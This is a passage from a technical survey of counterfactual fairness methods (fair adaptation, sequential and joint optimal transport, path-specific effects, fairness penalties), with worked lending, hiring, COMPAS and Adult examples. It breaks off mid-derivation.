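People who agree on which variables are resolving may still be unable to tell from data whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two causal models in which a feature X₁ is resolving. In the first, the group A influences X₁, which influences the outcome, and the most accurate predictor uses X₁ alone. In the second, A influences the outcome directly, the outcome influences another feature X₂, and the most accurate predictor is A + X₂. The equations make X₁ equal to A + X₂ in both models, so the data and the predictions are identical. Only the second predictor shows unresolved discrimination,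 because it uses A directly. This match requires finely tuned equations, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that similar cancellations arise naturally when people design predictors.

### Prior convictions and unequal policing

People disagree most about mediators such as prior convictions. A conviction arguably records something the person did and helps to predict reoffending, but it arguably also partly reflects how closely the police were watching. The law also varies, and some US states prohibit discrimination based on past convictions.

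Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish two starting points for such disputes. A sceptic suspects every path from the sensitive attribute to the prediction unless a resolving variable justifies it. A benevolent observer accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy, meaning a stand-in for the group such as a name or a visual feature. The sceptic would therefore adapt prior convictions unless someone justified leaving them alone, and the benevolent observer would adapt them only if someone objected.

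Nabi and Shpitser treated prior convictions as fair "for illustration" in their analysis of the COMPAS data. They estimated that changing a defendant's race from white to Black would multiply the odds of predicted reoffending by 1.3, with prior convictions held at the level they would have had if the defendant were white. This figure excludes any discrimination that led to the convictions, so it would be a poor estimate of total discrimination if the police had treated the groups unequally.

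Plečko and Meinshausen object that neither label fits if Black people have more convictions partly because they experience more policing. Making convictions resolving would keep the effect of policing, and making them non-resolving would remove every other effect of race as well. They propose an edge-specific version of fair adaptation, in which the developer judges each arrow into a variable separately. For a variable V, let S be the causes whose unfair influence should go and K the causes whose influence may stay. The new value is

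V* = g(S*, K, U),

where S* contains the adapted values of the first set, K keeps its original values, and U is the person's rank as before. If S is empty, V is resolving. If S contains all causes of V, this is ordinary adaptation.

An invented example shows the difference. Let P be the amount of policing a person experiences, and suppose that convictions equal P/2 + A + noise. Someone in group 1 with P = 4 and noise of 1 has 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 convictions. Their counterpart in group 0 would have P = 2.

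| Treatment of convictions | Adapted policing | Adapted convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving | 2 | 4 |
| Only the influence of policing removed | 2 | 3 |
| Not resolving | 2 | 2 |

The edge-specific version is an improvement, but it requires data on policing, or a substitute such as a postcode. It also requires a judgment about whether the remaining arrow, from race to convictions, is fair. Plečko and Meinshausen note that this arrow may stand for an unmeasured variable. If that variable were harsher prosecution, keeping the arrow would be hard to defend. Where no policing data exist, a developer can still run the adaptation twice, treating convictions as resolving and then as non-resolving, and report how much the decisions change.

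### Why the outcomes need adapting too

With resolving variables, adapting the features alone can fail, because the original outcomes in the training data still contain the group's effect. Plečko and Meinshausen give a linear example. A feature X is half a point higher on average in group 0, and the outcome is Y = X/2 + noise. A second feature R also differs between the groups, but it has no effect on Y. The developer accepts the difference in R and removes the one in X by subtracting half a point from everyone in group 0 (so group 1 is the baseline here). In terms of the adapted feature X*, the original outcome is

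Y = X*/2 + 1/4 + noise in group 0, and Y = X*/2 + noise in group 1.

Suppose the developer fits a regression that predicts Y from X* and R. The adapted feature cannot explain the remaining gap of a quarter point, but R can explain some of it because R is correlated with the group. The regression therefore gives R weight, and group 0 receives higher predictions because of a feature that affects nothing. The share of the gap that reappears in the predictions equals the share of R's variance that group membership explains. If that share is one half, the two groups' predictions differ by an eighth of a point on average.

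This predictor satisfies the condition stated earlier, since its predictions have the same distribution in both groups once R is fixed. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore add a limit on the gap between the groups:

average of Ŷ(A = 0) − Ŷ(A = 1) ≤ average of Y(A = 0) − Y(A = 0, R = R(1)).

R(1) is the values the resolving variables would have in group 1. The right-hand side is how much outcomes in group 0 would fall if only the resolving variables changed to those values. In the linear example, R has no effect on Y, so the right-hand side is zero and a gap of an eighth of a point is too large.

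In the education example, with salary as the outcome, men earn 42 on average and women 34. Men with women's average education of 12 years would earn 14 + 2 × 12 = 38. If education is a resolving variable, predicted salaries may therefore differ by at most 42 − 38 = 4. This limit applies in only one direction, so a predictor could still favour women.

Two ways of training satisfy the limit:

1. Train on the original features, group labels and outcomes, but make predictions from adapted records.
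2. Train on adapted features and adapted outcomes, and again make predictions from adapted records.

In the linear example, a model trained with the first option learns that Y = X/2 and gives R no weight, because R adds no information about Y once X is known. A model trained with the second option learns the same rule from X* and the adapted outcome Y*. Both models predict X*/2 for new people, which has the same average in each group. More generally, if the model learns the true average outcome for every record, the gap in predictions equals the permitted gap. With small samples this holds only approximately. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest choosing between the options by cross-validation, and they use the second in their own experiments. They warn against mixing adapted features with original outcomes, and against leaving variables out of the training data. For example, a model trained with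 the first option but without X and the group label would again give R a weight.

The limit applies to predicted probabilities, and turning these into yes/no decisions can enlarge the gap enormously. In another of their examples, the resolving variable justifies a difference of 0.164 in the average probability of a good outcome. Nearly everyone in one group is slightly above one half, and nearly everyone in the other is slightly below. A classifier with a threshold of one half therefore approves almost all of the first group and almost none of the second. (These figures fit noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Plečko and Meinshausen give 0.05 as the variance, which would make the gap in approvals about 0.71.)

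Accepting a mediator does not require accepting the extra disparity that thresholding adds, so *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes two degrees of business necessity. Under weak necessity, a pathway may affect the predicted probabilities, but thresholding must not add to the disparity along it. Under strong necessity, both the effect on the probabilities and the added disparity are acceptable.

### From demographic parity to calibration

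If no variable is resolving, fair adaptation gives demographic parity. If every feature is resolving, the features stay as they are, and a good predictor will often be calibrated instead. Calibration requires that people with the same predicted probability have the same rate of positive outcomes in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = p, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = p, A = 1) for every p.

A lender with calibrated predictions may approve many more men than women, but among applicants with a predicted repayment probability of 80%, about 80% of the men and 80% of the women repay. Calibration and demographic parity are incompatible unless the outcome is unrelated to the group. Choosing which mediators count as resolving variables allows compromises between the two.

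Accepting the group differences in every mediator as fair does not guarantee calibration. Calibration also depends on how well the predictor is trained, and the proof by Plečko and Meinshausen assumes that the group affects the outcome only through the features. If sex also affected repayment directly, the adaptation would still remove that effect, and predictions would no longer match women's recorded repayment rates.

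Plečko and Meinshausen tested the range on two simulated datasets, with 5,000 people for training and 5,000 for testing in each of ten runs. They measured AUC, the parity gap and a calibration score. The calibration score is the difference between the two groups' outcome rates within bins of predicted probability, averaged across the bins, and lower is better.

The first dataset has five independent features, each 0.25 higher on average in group 0, and the log-odds of a positive outcome are their sum. As the researchers made the features resolving one by one, AUC and the parity gap rose and the calibration score fell. This follows from the equations, since each resolving feature restores 0.25 of the difference in average log-odds, up to 1.25 for all five. Reweighing, which aims at demographic parity, predicted more accurately than fair adaptation without resolving variables but did not completely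 remove the disparity.

In the second dataset, the group affects X₁ and X₂ directly and X₃ only through X₂. The same trade-off appeared across all possible sets of resolving variables. Making X₂ resolving had almost the same result as making both X₂ and X₃ resolving, because once X₂ keeps its original value, nothing in X₃ remains to adapt. A developer who accepts one mediator as fair therefore also accepts its effects on later variables, unless the group affects those variables in some other way.

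These experiments confirm that the method behaves as intended when the graph is correct, but they can't establish which point on the range a developer should choose.

### What path-specific methods constrain

Nabi and Shpitser start from whole paths instead of variables, defining discrimination as an effect of the sensitive attribute on the outcome along paths that people have judged unfair. They fit the model by maximum likelihood while keeping the average effect within chosen bounds. In the Adult data, they disallowed the direct effect of sex on income and its effect through marital status. Together, these effects multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16. Restricting this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%.

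Because this method constrains an average, unfair effects on individuals can cancel out. If a model raised half of all women's scores by ten points because of their sex and lowered the other half's by ten, the average effect would be zero. Fair adaptation imposes a stricter condition. Plečko and Meinshausen prove that this condition makes the average effect outside the resolving variables zero, but a zero average does not imply the condition.

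Chiappa and Gillam call a decision about an individual fair if it would have been the same had the person's sensitive attribute differed along the unfair paths only. They compute the counterfactual in the usual three steps, but change the attribute only along those paths. If education is a fair path, the woman in the lending example gets a corrected salary of 42, the same as under fair adaptation.

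They tested the method on a version of the Berkeley data to which they had added discrimination against women. A predictor using sex and department was 71.6% accurate, and one using only the fair path through department was 67.9% accurate. Their method was 67.1% accurate, so it lost little fair information.

The two approaches differ most in how much of a person's record they use. For the Adult data, Nabi and Shpitser predict only from sex and features that sex does not influence, such as age, and average over everything else. In the lending example, this would give every woman the same prediction, whatever her education and salary. Chiappa and Gillam criticise this loss of information. On the Adult data, their method was 80.2% accurate after 8,000 training steps, compared with 82.9% without the correction. After 20,000 steps, its accuracy had fallen to 74.0%, which they describe as the level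 of a dummy classifier, so the result depends heavily on when training stops.

Nabi and Shpitser average because, they argue, there is no unique way to say what a person's features would have been in a fair world. Chiappa and Gillam get a single answer by assuming that the noise would have stayed the same, and fair adaptation gets one by assuming that ranks would have stayed the same. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that carrying information about an individual into the counterfactual world requires an explicit model of this unobserved noise. The higher accuracy therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can test.

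The noise estimates can also have an error that is detectable from data. If the assumed equations are too simple, the estimated noise includes part of the group's effect, and the correction reintroduces it. Chiappa and Gillam add a training penalty that pushes the estimated noise towards the same distribution in both groups. Fair adaptation doesn't need this penalty because, if the estimates are accurate, within-group ranks have the same distribution in both groups by construction.

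Judging every path also takes more work than naming a few resolving variables. Kilbertus and colleagues call it tedious in practice and think resolving variables and proxies cover most relevant cases. Plečko and colleagues list choosing separately for each path as a future extension of their software.

Methods that only restrict unfair paths do not limit how strongly a predictor may use the fair ones. Suppose that women's shorter education lowers their repayment rate by 2 percentage points, and a lender accepts education as a fair path. A model that lowered women's predicted repayment rate by 6 points because of their education would have no effect along an unfair path, but it would exaggerate a real difference. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, propose that the effect on the prediction along each accepted path should equal the effect on the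 actual outcome along the same path. Under this rule, the effect of education in the lender's model should lower women's predicted repayment rate by exactly 2 points on average.

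## Transport that follows the causal graph, and transport that ignores it

Sorting paths into fair and unfair requires a causal graph. Fair adaptation also follows one, but the flip test ignores it and uses joint optimal transport, which moves all of a person's features together. Agathe Fernandes Machado, Arthur Charpentier and Ewen Gallic connected the two approaches in *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (AAAI 2025). Their method, sequential transport, applies optimal transport to one feature at a time in the order of the causal graph.

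### From Knothe's rearrangement to the causal graph

Sequential transport adapts Knothe's rearrangement. Murray Rosenblatt described the underlying idea in 1952, and Herbert Knothe extended it in 1957 in work on convex bodies. To carry the women's distribution to the men's, the rearrangement first matches one feature by rank. It then matches each remaining feature in turn, by rank among people with the same values of the features already moved. After the last step, the women's transported features have exactly the men's joint distribution.

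This works for any order of the features, but different orders can give the same person different counterparts, and Knothe's construction gives no reason to prefer one. Sequential transport takes the order from the causal graph and conditions each step only on a feature's direct causes. As in fair adaptation, it finds the rank of a woman's feature value among women with the same causes, then assigns her the value at that rank among men whose causes match her transported ones. When neither of two features affects the other, the graph allows more than one order, but Fernandes Machado and colleagues point out that the choice among these orders doesn't change the counterpart.

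Few women in the data have exactly the same causes as the woman in question, so the algorithm gives more weight to people whose causes are close:

1. Sort the features so that each comes after its causes.
2. For the next feature, weight the women by how close their causes are to hers, and the men by how close their causes are to her transported causes.
3. Find her rank among the weighted women.
4. Give her the value at that rank among the weighted men.
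5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no features remain.

To handle thousands of people, one can compute the distributions once on a grid and look up the values. With k points per variable, a feature with d causes needs k^(d+1) cells, so 15 points and four causes require about 760,000. Another variant weights people by distance instead of using a grid. In both versions, conditional distributions still become harder to estimate as the number of causes grows.

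### How it differs from fair adaptation

For continuous features, the two methods produce the same counterpart if they use the same graph and exact distributions, so the woman with 13 years of education and a salary of 38 again gets a counterpart with 15 years of education and a salary of 46. Both methods assume that the graph is known and that nothing in it causes the sensitive attribute.

Fair adaptation assumes that she would keep her quantiles if she were a man (quantile preservation). Under that assumption, (15, 46) is her counterfactual record. Sequential transport can define her counterpart without the assumption, but (15, 46) then describes only a corresponding position among men.

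Fair adaptation also normally uses quantile regression forests for estimation, while sequential transport uses the weighted distributions described above. The two methods treat categories differently as well. Fair adaptation prepares data for training, while Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic used sequential transport only to audit models and left training to future work.

### One applicant with three counterparts

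Suppose a firm records a test score and an interview score. Among both women and men, the scores are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They are independent among women and have a correlation of 0.6 among men. The firm accepts anyone whose interview score is at least 0.5, so it rejects a woman with a test score of 1 and an interview score of 0.

Each method multiplies her pair of scores by a matrix. In the table, a semicolon separates the two rows of each matrix, and the last column gives the share of all women whose decision differs from their counterpart's.

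| Method | Matrix | Counterpart of (1, 0) | Decision on counterpart | Women who flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimal transport | (0.95, 0.32; 0.32, 0.95) | (0.95, 0.32) | rejected | 9% |
| Test score moved first | (1, 0; 0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0.6) | accepted | 18% |
| Interview score moved first | (0.8, 0.6; 0, 1) | (0.8, 0) | rejected | none |

Joint optimal transport that minimizes mean squared distance uses the symmetric matrix whose square is the men's covariance matrix. Moving the test score first instead leaves the woman's test score at 1, because test scores have the same distribution in both groups. Her interview score is exactly average for women with that test score, so it moves to the average for men with that test score, which is 0.6.

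Moving the interview score first leaves that score at 0. Men with an interview score of 0 have test scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.8. She is one standard deviation above the average for women with her interview score, so her test score becomes 0.8. (An appendix to the AAAI paper uses the transpose of the test-first matrix for this order. That would give the moved women's test scores a variance of 1.36 instead of 1.)

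All three maps turn the women's distribution into the men's, and the firm accepts 31% of each group. The data don't favour any one map, so choosing between them requires knowing how the scores arise. If interviewers see the test results and give men, but not women, credit for good ones, the test score influences the interview score and should move first. The flip then reflects a real grievance, because a man with her test result would have had a better interview on average. If instead the interview comes first and only men who do well in it receive coaching for the test, the interview score should move first, and nobody flips.

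Joint optimal transport is designed to minimize average squared movement, which is about 0.21 here, compared with 0.40 for either sequential map. But its matches depend on how much weight each feature gets. If squared differences in test scores count five times as much, her joint counterpart becomes (0.99, 0.51), which the firm accepts. If they count a hundred times as much, it is about (1, 0.6), the same as under the test-first map. Guillaume Carlier and colleagues proved in 2010 that optimal transport generally converges to Knothe's rearrangement as each feature comes to count vastly more than the next.

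Sequential transport does not depend on units, because any increasing change of scale preserves ranks. But the result depends on which variables the analyst puts in the graph. If the firm recorded the sum and difference of the two scores, moving these one at a time would give (0.95, 0.32), the same as joint transport.

Leaving out the arrow between the two scores would be easier to detect than reversing it, because with the arrow left out, the women's scores would still be uncorrelated after transport.

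In a simulated example, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic found a smaller effect of the arrow's direction. A person with a predicted score of 18.2% had a counterpart with 61.4% under one direction and 56.3% under the other, while joint transport gave 56.5%. Because the features move separately, they could also divide the increase of 43.2 points into −10.7 from changing the group label, +15.6 from one feature and +38.2 from the other. (The formula they print for the score would make the effect of the label positive, so there is probably a sign error.)

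They also tested wrong graphs directly and found that the counterparts hardly changed. But this was an easy test, because the two features were independent within each group and the wrong graphs only added an unnecessary arrow between them. Conditioning on an unrelated feature affects only the estimation error.

### Agreement on law school data, disagreement on Adult and COMPAS

For the law school data, *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* assumes that race affects undergraduate grades and entrance exam scores, and that grades also affect exam scores. Logistic regressions predict whether a student's first-year law grade will be above the median. The three methods find nearly the same average gap between Black students and their counterparts. For the model that uses race, this gap is about 0.37, compared with 0.22 when only the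 recorded race is changed.

At a threshold of one half, the model that uses race gave a favourable prediction to almost none of the Black students who finished above the median. For their counterparts, the rate was 64% with joint transport, 66% with fair adaptation and 68% with sequential transport, compared with 65% for White students. Among the counterparts of Black students who finished below the median, between 57% and 64% received a favourable prediction, compared with 51% of White students who finished below the median. These favourable predictions for the counterparts need not be errors, because the outcomes are those of the actual students and might have been different for the counterparts.

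The agreement does not hold on the Adult and COMPAS data, which include categorical as well as numerical variables. The table shows the average change in predicted probability when women (Adult) or non-white defendants (COMPAS) are replaced by their counterparts.

| | Joint transport | Fair adaptation | Sequential transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, model uses sex | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Adult, model ignores sex | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
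| COMPAS, model uses race | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| COMPAS, model ignores race | −0.09 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Methods that reproduce the other group's distribution exactly must agree on these averages, so at most one method per row can be exact. On COMPAS, even the sign of the average depends on the method. The figures don't show how much of the disagreement comes from the graph, estimation error or the treatment of categories, but an auditor shouldn't rely on a single method with data like these.

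### Categories as points in a triangle

For a categorical variable such as occupation, the AAAI version of sequential transport fits a model to the men's data, uses it to predict the probability of each occupation from the transported values of its causes for a given woman, and draws an occupation from those probabilities. The draw does not depend on her actual occupation. Suppose half of the women and half of the men work in sales, the rest teach, and occupation has no causes in the graph. The method then assigns about half of the women a different occupation, even though the two groups already have the same distribution.

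*Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals* replaces the draw with a deterministic map. A classifier predicts each person's category from their other features, and the predicted probabilities become the person's position. With three categories, this position is a point in a triangle, or more generally a simplex, whose corners are the categories. Unlike occupations, these points have distances between them, so optimal transport can move them without anyone having to order the categories.

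The paper gives two ways to do this. One turns the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ into the logarithms of p₁/p₃ and p₂/p₃ (or a similar set of log-ratios), which can take any value. It then treats these as normally distributed, applies the linear optimal map for normal distributions, and converts the result back into probabilities. The other matches individuals directly, with the cost of moving from p to q defined as

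log(average of qᵢ/pᵢ) − average of log(qᵢ/pᵢ).

This cost depends on ratios of probabilities. With two categories, raising a probability from 1% to 2% costs about 300 times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

One woman in the German Credit data had borrowed to buy equipment. The classifier gave her probabilities of 11% for cars, 79% for equipment and 9% for other purposes. Matching paired her with three men, and the two who had also borrowed for equipment received 91% of the weight. The linear map gave her 16%, 70% and 15% for the same three categories. Both results suggest that her counterpart also borrowed for equipment.

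Marital status in the Adult data is harder to transport, because about 62% of the men but only 14% of the women are married. With a detailed logistic classifier, the women's transported probabilities averaged 67% married, 25% never married and 8% separated, while the men's actual shares were 62%, 27% and 12%. These differences probably arise because many points lie close to the edge of the triangle, where the assumption of normality fails.

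Unlike a random draw, the simplex method gives the same answer every time, so two applicants with identical records have identical counterparts. But the quality of the result depends on the classifier, which may misplace people before transport begins. For example, the classifier gave one applicant who had borrowed for a car a 41% probability for cars and 42% for equipment. Rare categories may have to be merged for the classifier to work at all.

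Like the random draw, the simplex method takes account of a person's own category only as far as other features reveal it. A nurse and an engineer whose other features are identical occupy the same point and get the same counterpart. The discrete transport in fair adaptation starts from the actual category and moves nobody if the groups have the same proportions. For auditing individuals, losing the actual category seems more serious than the arbitrary order or equal costs that fair adaptation requires.

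Turning the transported probabilities back into a category is also difficult, because choosing the most probable one can badly distort the proportions. If every transported woman had a 62% probability of being married, this rule would classify them all as married. Fernandes Machado and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that assigns the points to corners, each representing a category, so that the total squared distance is as small as possible while the proportions match the men's. A woman's category then depends partly on the other women in the sample.

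### Splitting a disparity for each person

In March 2026, Fernandes Machado and colleagues extended sequential transport to mediation analysis, which separates the part of a group difference that runs through mediators from the rest. Traditional methods mostly do this for averages, but sequential transport gives each person a counterpart, so it can do this for individuals.

Let r₁(x) be the average outcome among women with features x, and r₀(x) the same for men. For a woman with features x and counterpart x*,

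indirect part = r₁(x*) − r₁(x),

direct part = r₀(x*) − r₁(x*).

Their sum, r₀(x*) − r₁(x), is the total difference. Suppose that 70% of women with 13 years of education and a salary of 38 repay their loans. Among people with 15 years of education and a salary of 46, 78% of women and 81% of men do. The indirect part is then 8 percentage points and the direct part is 3.

Stopping the transport after each mediator also divides the indirect part among the mediators. The final counterpart is the same for every order consistent with the graph, but each mediator's contribution can change with the order if the effect of one mediator depends on another.

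Estimating r₁(x*) requires data on women who resemble men. If hardly any women have a salary of 46, the model has to extrapolate. Fernandes Machado and colleagues make this an explicit condition by allowing a probability of at most η that a counterpart falls outside the range of the person's own group.

Two consistency results establish that a person's estimated counterpart converges, as the samples grow, to the one that exact distributions would give. Convergence requires a correct graph, accurate and smooth estimates of the conditional distributions, and ranks that are not too close to 0 or 1. Categorical features also require a stable transport solution and one transported probability that is clearly the largest. The proof moves through the graph one feature at a time, showing that small errors in a feature's transported causes produce only small errors in that feature.

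The other result is about the estimates of the direct and indirect parts. If the outcome models are also accurate, the probability of an error larger than any chosen size is eventually at most η. With η = 0.1, the estimates could remain wrong for one person in ten no matter how much data there is. Neither theorem gives a rate of convergence, and the target in both is the transport counterpart, even if it differs from what would have happened to the person.

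### Simulations and COMPAS

In linear models with normal noise, sequential transport reproduces the textbook formulas for direct and indirect effects. If a mediator is X = αA + noise and the outcome is Y = βX + γA + noise, the average indirect effect is αβ and the average direct effect is γ.

A simulation with two mediators shows how much less certain the individual figures are. The outcome is 2X₁ − 1.5X₂ + 3A + noise, so the direct part is exactly 3 for everyone. The mediators have mean −1 in one group and 1 in the other, and their correlation also differs between the groups. With 500 people, Fernandes Machado and colleagues obtained these estimates for two individuals:

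| | Joint transport | X₁ moved first | X₂ moved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person at (−1.5, −1.4), indirect | 1.3 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Same person, direct | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Person at (−2.4, −3.8), indirect | 4.2 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Same person, direct | 4.5 | 3.3 | 7.6 |

The indirect part changes sign for one person when the order changes. The simulation doesn't specify which mediator causes the other, so there is no correct value to compare these figures with. But the direct estimate of 7.6 is clearly wrong, probably because the outcome models had to extrapolate. They are random forests, which cannot continue a trend beyond their data.

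Averages were more reliable. Over 200 simulated samples, the transport methods tended to overestimate the indirect part of the effect and underestimate the direct part, and these errors largely cancelled in the total. In another 200 samples with a categorical mediator, each with 400 people in one group and 200 in the other, all the transport methods gave similar averages, and sequential transport varied slightly less than joint transport. This comparison measured how stable the methods were and how closely they agreed, but not how close they came to the true effects.

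For COMPAS, the researchers moved non-white defendants to the white group and measured the change in the probability of reoffending within two years. They interpreted the result as a description of group differences, not as an effect of race. In their simplified graph, race influences age, prior offences and the degree of the charge. Normalizing flows are neural networks that learn invertible equations for the variables. The entropy penalty makes joint transport easier to compute by matching each person with many partners.

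| Method | Indirect | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mediation analysis | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Normalizing flows | −0.06 | 0.00 | −0.06 |
| Joint transport | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.09 |
| Joint transport with entropy penalty | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Fair adaptation | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Sequential transport | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.08 |

Fernandes Machado and colleagues conclude that mediators account for about two thirds of the disparity under sequential transport, though the rounded figures suggest three quarters. Prior offences and the degree of the charge contribute most, and age contributes modestly.

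The other rows make it hard to trust any particular split. Mediators account for the entire disparity under two methods and none of it under fair adaptation. The last result is surprising because fair adaptation and sequential transport use the same graph here and the same formula for continuous features. The difference must come from estimation or from the treatment of counts and categories. The sequential total of −0.08 also differs from the changes of 0.02 and 0.00 in the AAAI paper, which used logistic regression and more features.

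If the maps are exact and the outcome models are accurate, the average total equals the difference between the two groups' actual reoffending rates, however people are matched. An auditor can compute that difference directly and set aside any method whose average total differs from it. In the penalised version, each counterpart is an average of many partners, which pulls counterparts towards the middle of the group and probably explains the total of zero. A method that passes this check could still divide the total wrongly between direct and indirect parts.

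### Using the structural equations as well

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, build more causal knowledge into the transport. They aim to train models that perform well even if the true distribution differs somewhat from the data. This requires deciding which distributions count as close to the data, and under ordinary optimal transport, many unrealistic ones do.

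Earlier researchers restricted the couplings in stages. Adapted transport follows the order of the variables, and a version by Patrick Cheridito and Stephan Eckstein follows the arrows of the graph. Ehyaei and colleagues object that a graph does not show how strong an effect is, so a distribution in which a weak link becomes strong still counts as realistic. Structural causal optimal transport therefore keeps the equations fixed and lets only the noise distribution change. A relaxed version replaces this rule with a penalty, which allows an efficient algorithm. Even when the equations are estimated, the solution converges to the true one.

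The method was not designed to find counterparts, but the earlier examples show what it would do if used that way. In the lending example, an extra year of education adds 2 to the salary of men and women alike. The groups' equations differ only by constants, which can be treated as part of the noise. If the transport cost is a sum over the noise terms, transporting each term by rank gives (15, 46) again. In the hiring example, test scores affect interviews among men but not among women. No change in independent noise can produce that difference, so the strict version has no permitted coupling and would fail in this case, where discrimination changes how one feature affects another.

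Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, transport one person's possible noise values instead of a whole group. They study backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every equation intact and describe what background conditions would have led to a different event. In their example, one stop signal controls two production lines, and both have stopped. If someone had intervened to keep line A running, line B would still have stopped. In the backtracking counterfactual, line A keeps running because there was no stop signal, so line B keeps running too.

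Many noise values may be compatible with the observed facts, so Liu and colleagues start from the whole distribution of those values and move each one to the nearest value that produces the alternative event. A variant also requires the new noise terms to be independent of each other. Both versions need a fully known structural causal model, which is much more than sequential transport requires.

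If the sensitive attribute is a root node, the basic version changes only that attribute's own noise and gives the usual counterfactual. If the attribute has causes, the two counterfactuals can differ. In the earlier example, where religion depends partly on region of birth, a backtracking counterfactual that changes a person's religion might also change where they were born. A lender's model that uses only that region could then give them a different decision, even though the model is counterfactually fair in the usual sense.

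## Training a predictor that treats counterparts alike

Fair adaptation changes decisions by rewriting people's records. A developer can instead leave the records unchanged and use counterparts to constrain or correct the predictor. The developer can penalise the model during training for treating matched people differently, average its predictions for a person and their counterpart, or match people by their scores rather than their features.

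### A penalty for treating matched people differently

De Lara and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training objective. For two groups with a coupling π, they choose the model h that minimises

average of ℓ(h(X, A), Y) + λ · average of (h(x, 1) − h(x′, 0))² over pairs (x, x′) drawn from π.

The loss ℓ measures prediction error, and λ sets the weight given to treating both members of a pair equally. Russell and colleagues proposed a similar penalty in 2017, but took the counterparts from causal models they assumed to be known. De Lara and colleagues take them from optimal transport on the training data.

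Suppose 40% of a lender's applicants are women, and take the woman with 13 years of education and a salary of 38 again. Women with her record repay 70% of the time, and men with her counterpart's record repay 81% of the time. If the loss is squared error and the model can choose its prediction for each record freely, the penalty shrinks a gap of d between two such predictions to

d / (1 + λ/(p₀p₁)),

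where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of men and women. With λ = 1, the gap falls from 11 percentage points to about 2, and the predictions are about 75% and 77%. As λ grows, both approach 76.6%, the average of 70% and 81% weighted by the groups' shares. A linear model can't adjust each prediction separately, so it may have to give up more accuracy to close the same gap.

The developer needs the matching only for training. For a new applicant, the model uses only that person's features and group. But at any finite λ, a particular person's prediction may still differ from their counterpart's.

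De Lara and colleagues prove that the procedure is consistent. As the training data grow, the objective's true value for the trained model converges, with probability one, to the lowest value any model in the chosen class can achieve. The theorem requires the following:

- The matching minimises squared distance, and the optimal coupling is unique (which holds if the features have densities).
- The predictor is linear in some smooth transformation of the features, and its coefficients are bounded.
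- Features and outcomes are bounded, and the loss changes at a limited rate as the coefficients change.

Uniqueness is not guaranteed for data with many categories, such as Adult. The theorem also takes the coupling as given, so it guarantees the best trade-off between accuracy and equal treatment of these pairs, even if they are the wrong pairs.

The experiments used four datasets. In one of them, Communities and Crime, each record describes an American community rather than a person, and the groups are communities with and without a Black majority.

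| Data | Task | Features | Training records | Test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | 35 | 32,724 | 16,118 |
| COMPAS | reoffending | 6 | 4,120 | 2,030 |
| Law school | first-year grade | 2 | 13,109 | 6,458 |
| Communities and Crime | violent crime rate | 97 | 1,335 | 659 |

De Lara and colleagues tried eleven values of λ between 0.0001 and 10 and repeated everything for 10 random splits of the data. They used logistic models for the two yes/no outcomes and linear regression for the others. They compared their method with an unpenalised model, the best constant prediction, and a method by Zafar and colleagues that maximises accuracy under a group fairness constraint. They measured prediction error, the difference between the groups' predictions, and the share of people who receive the same prediction as their counterpart with a probability of at least 90%.

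As λ increased, more people received the same prediction as their counterparts, accuracy fell, and the gap between groups usually narrowed. Zafar and colleagues' method reached the same level of demographic parity while losing less accuracy, but it was worse at treating counterparts alike. Each method did better on the criterion it was trained for, as one would expect.

The fairness measure is lenient for the two numerical outcomes because it counts two predictions as equal if they differ by no more than half the average difference between two randomly chosen outcomes. For normally distributed outcomes, this tolerance is 0.56 standard deviations of the outcome, and predictions usually vary less than outcomes do.

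On the law school data, the group-fair model behaved much like a perfectly fair one. De Lara and colleagues suspect that the two criteria can't differ much for a linear model with so few features. This may be because the transport map there is close to a constant shift. If every counterpart differs from the original person by the same amount, a linear model gives all matched pairs the same difference in predictions, so equal average predictions across groups imply equal predictions within every pair.

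The transport penalty also reduced unfairness as measured by a linear causal model of the law school data. The reduction was almost exactly as large as the reduction between transported pairs, and the predictions did not become constant. However, this was an easy test, because the causal model's counterparts nearly coincide with the transported ones.

### Averaging the predictions for a person and their counterpart

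A developer can also compute the weighted average of 76.6% directly, without retraining the model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove that no counterfactually fair predictor is more accurate than this one, if the original model is the best possible. Their predictor is

p(a) · h(x, a) + p(a′) · h(x′, a′),

where x′ is the person's counterpart in the other group a′, and p(a) and p(a′) are the groups' shares of the population. They assume that the noise is independent of the sensitive attribute and that a person's features and group determine it exactly, so everyone has one counterpart.

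For squared error, the proof is short. Let m₁ and m₀ be the average outcomes of women and men with the same noise. A fair predictor must give all of them the same prediction c. Because the noise has the same distribution in both groups, a share p₁ of these people are women, so the avoidable error is

p₁(c − m₁)² + p₀(c − m₀)².

The weighted average of m₁ and m₀ minimises this expression and leaves an error of p₀p₁(m₁ − m₀)². The accuracy cost of counterfactual fairness is therefore

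p₀p₁ · average of (m₁ − m₀)²,

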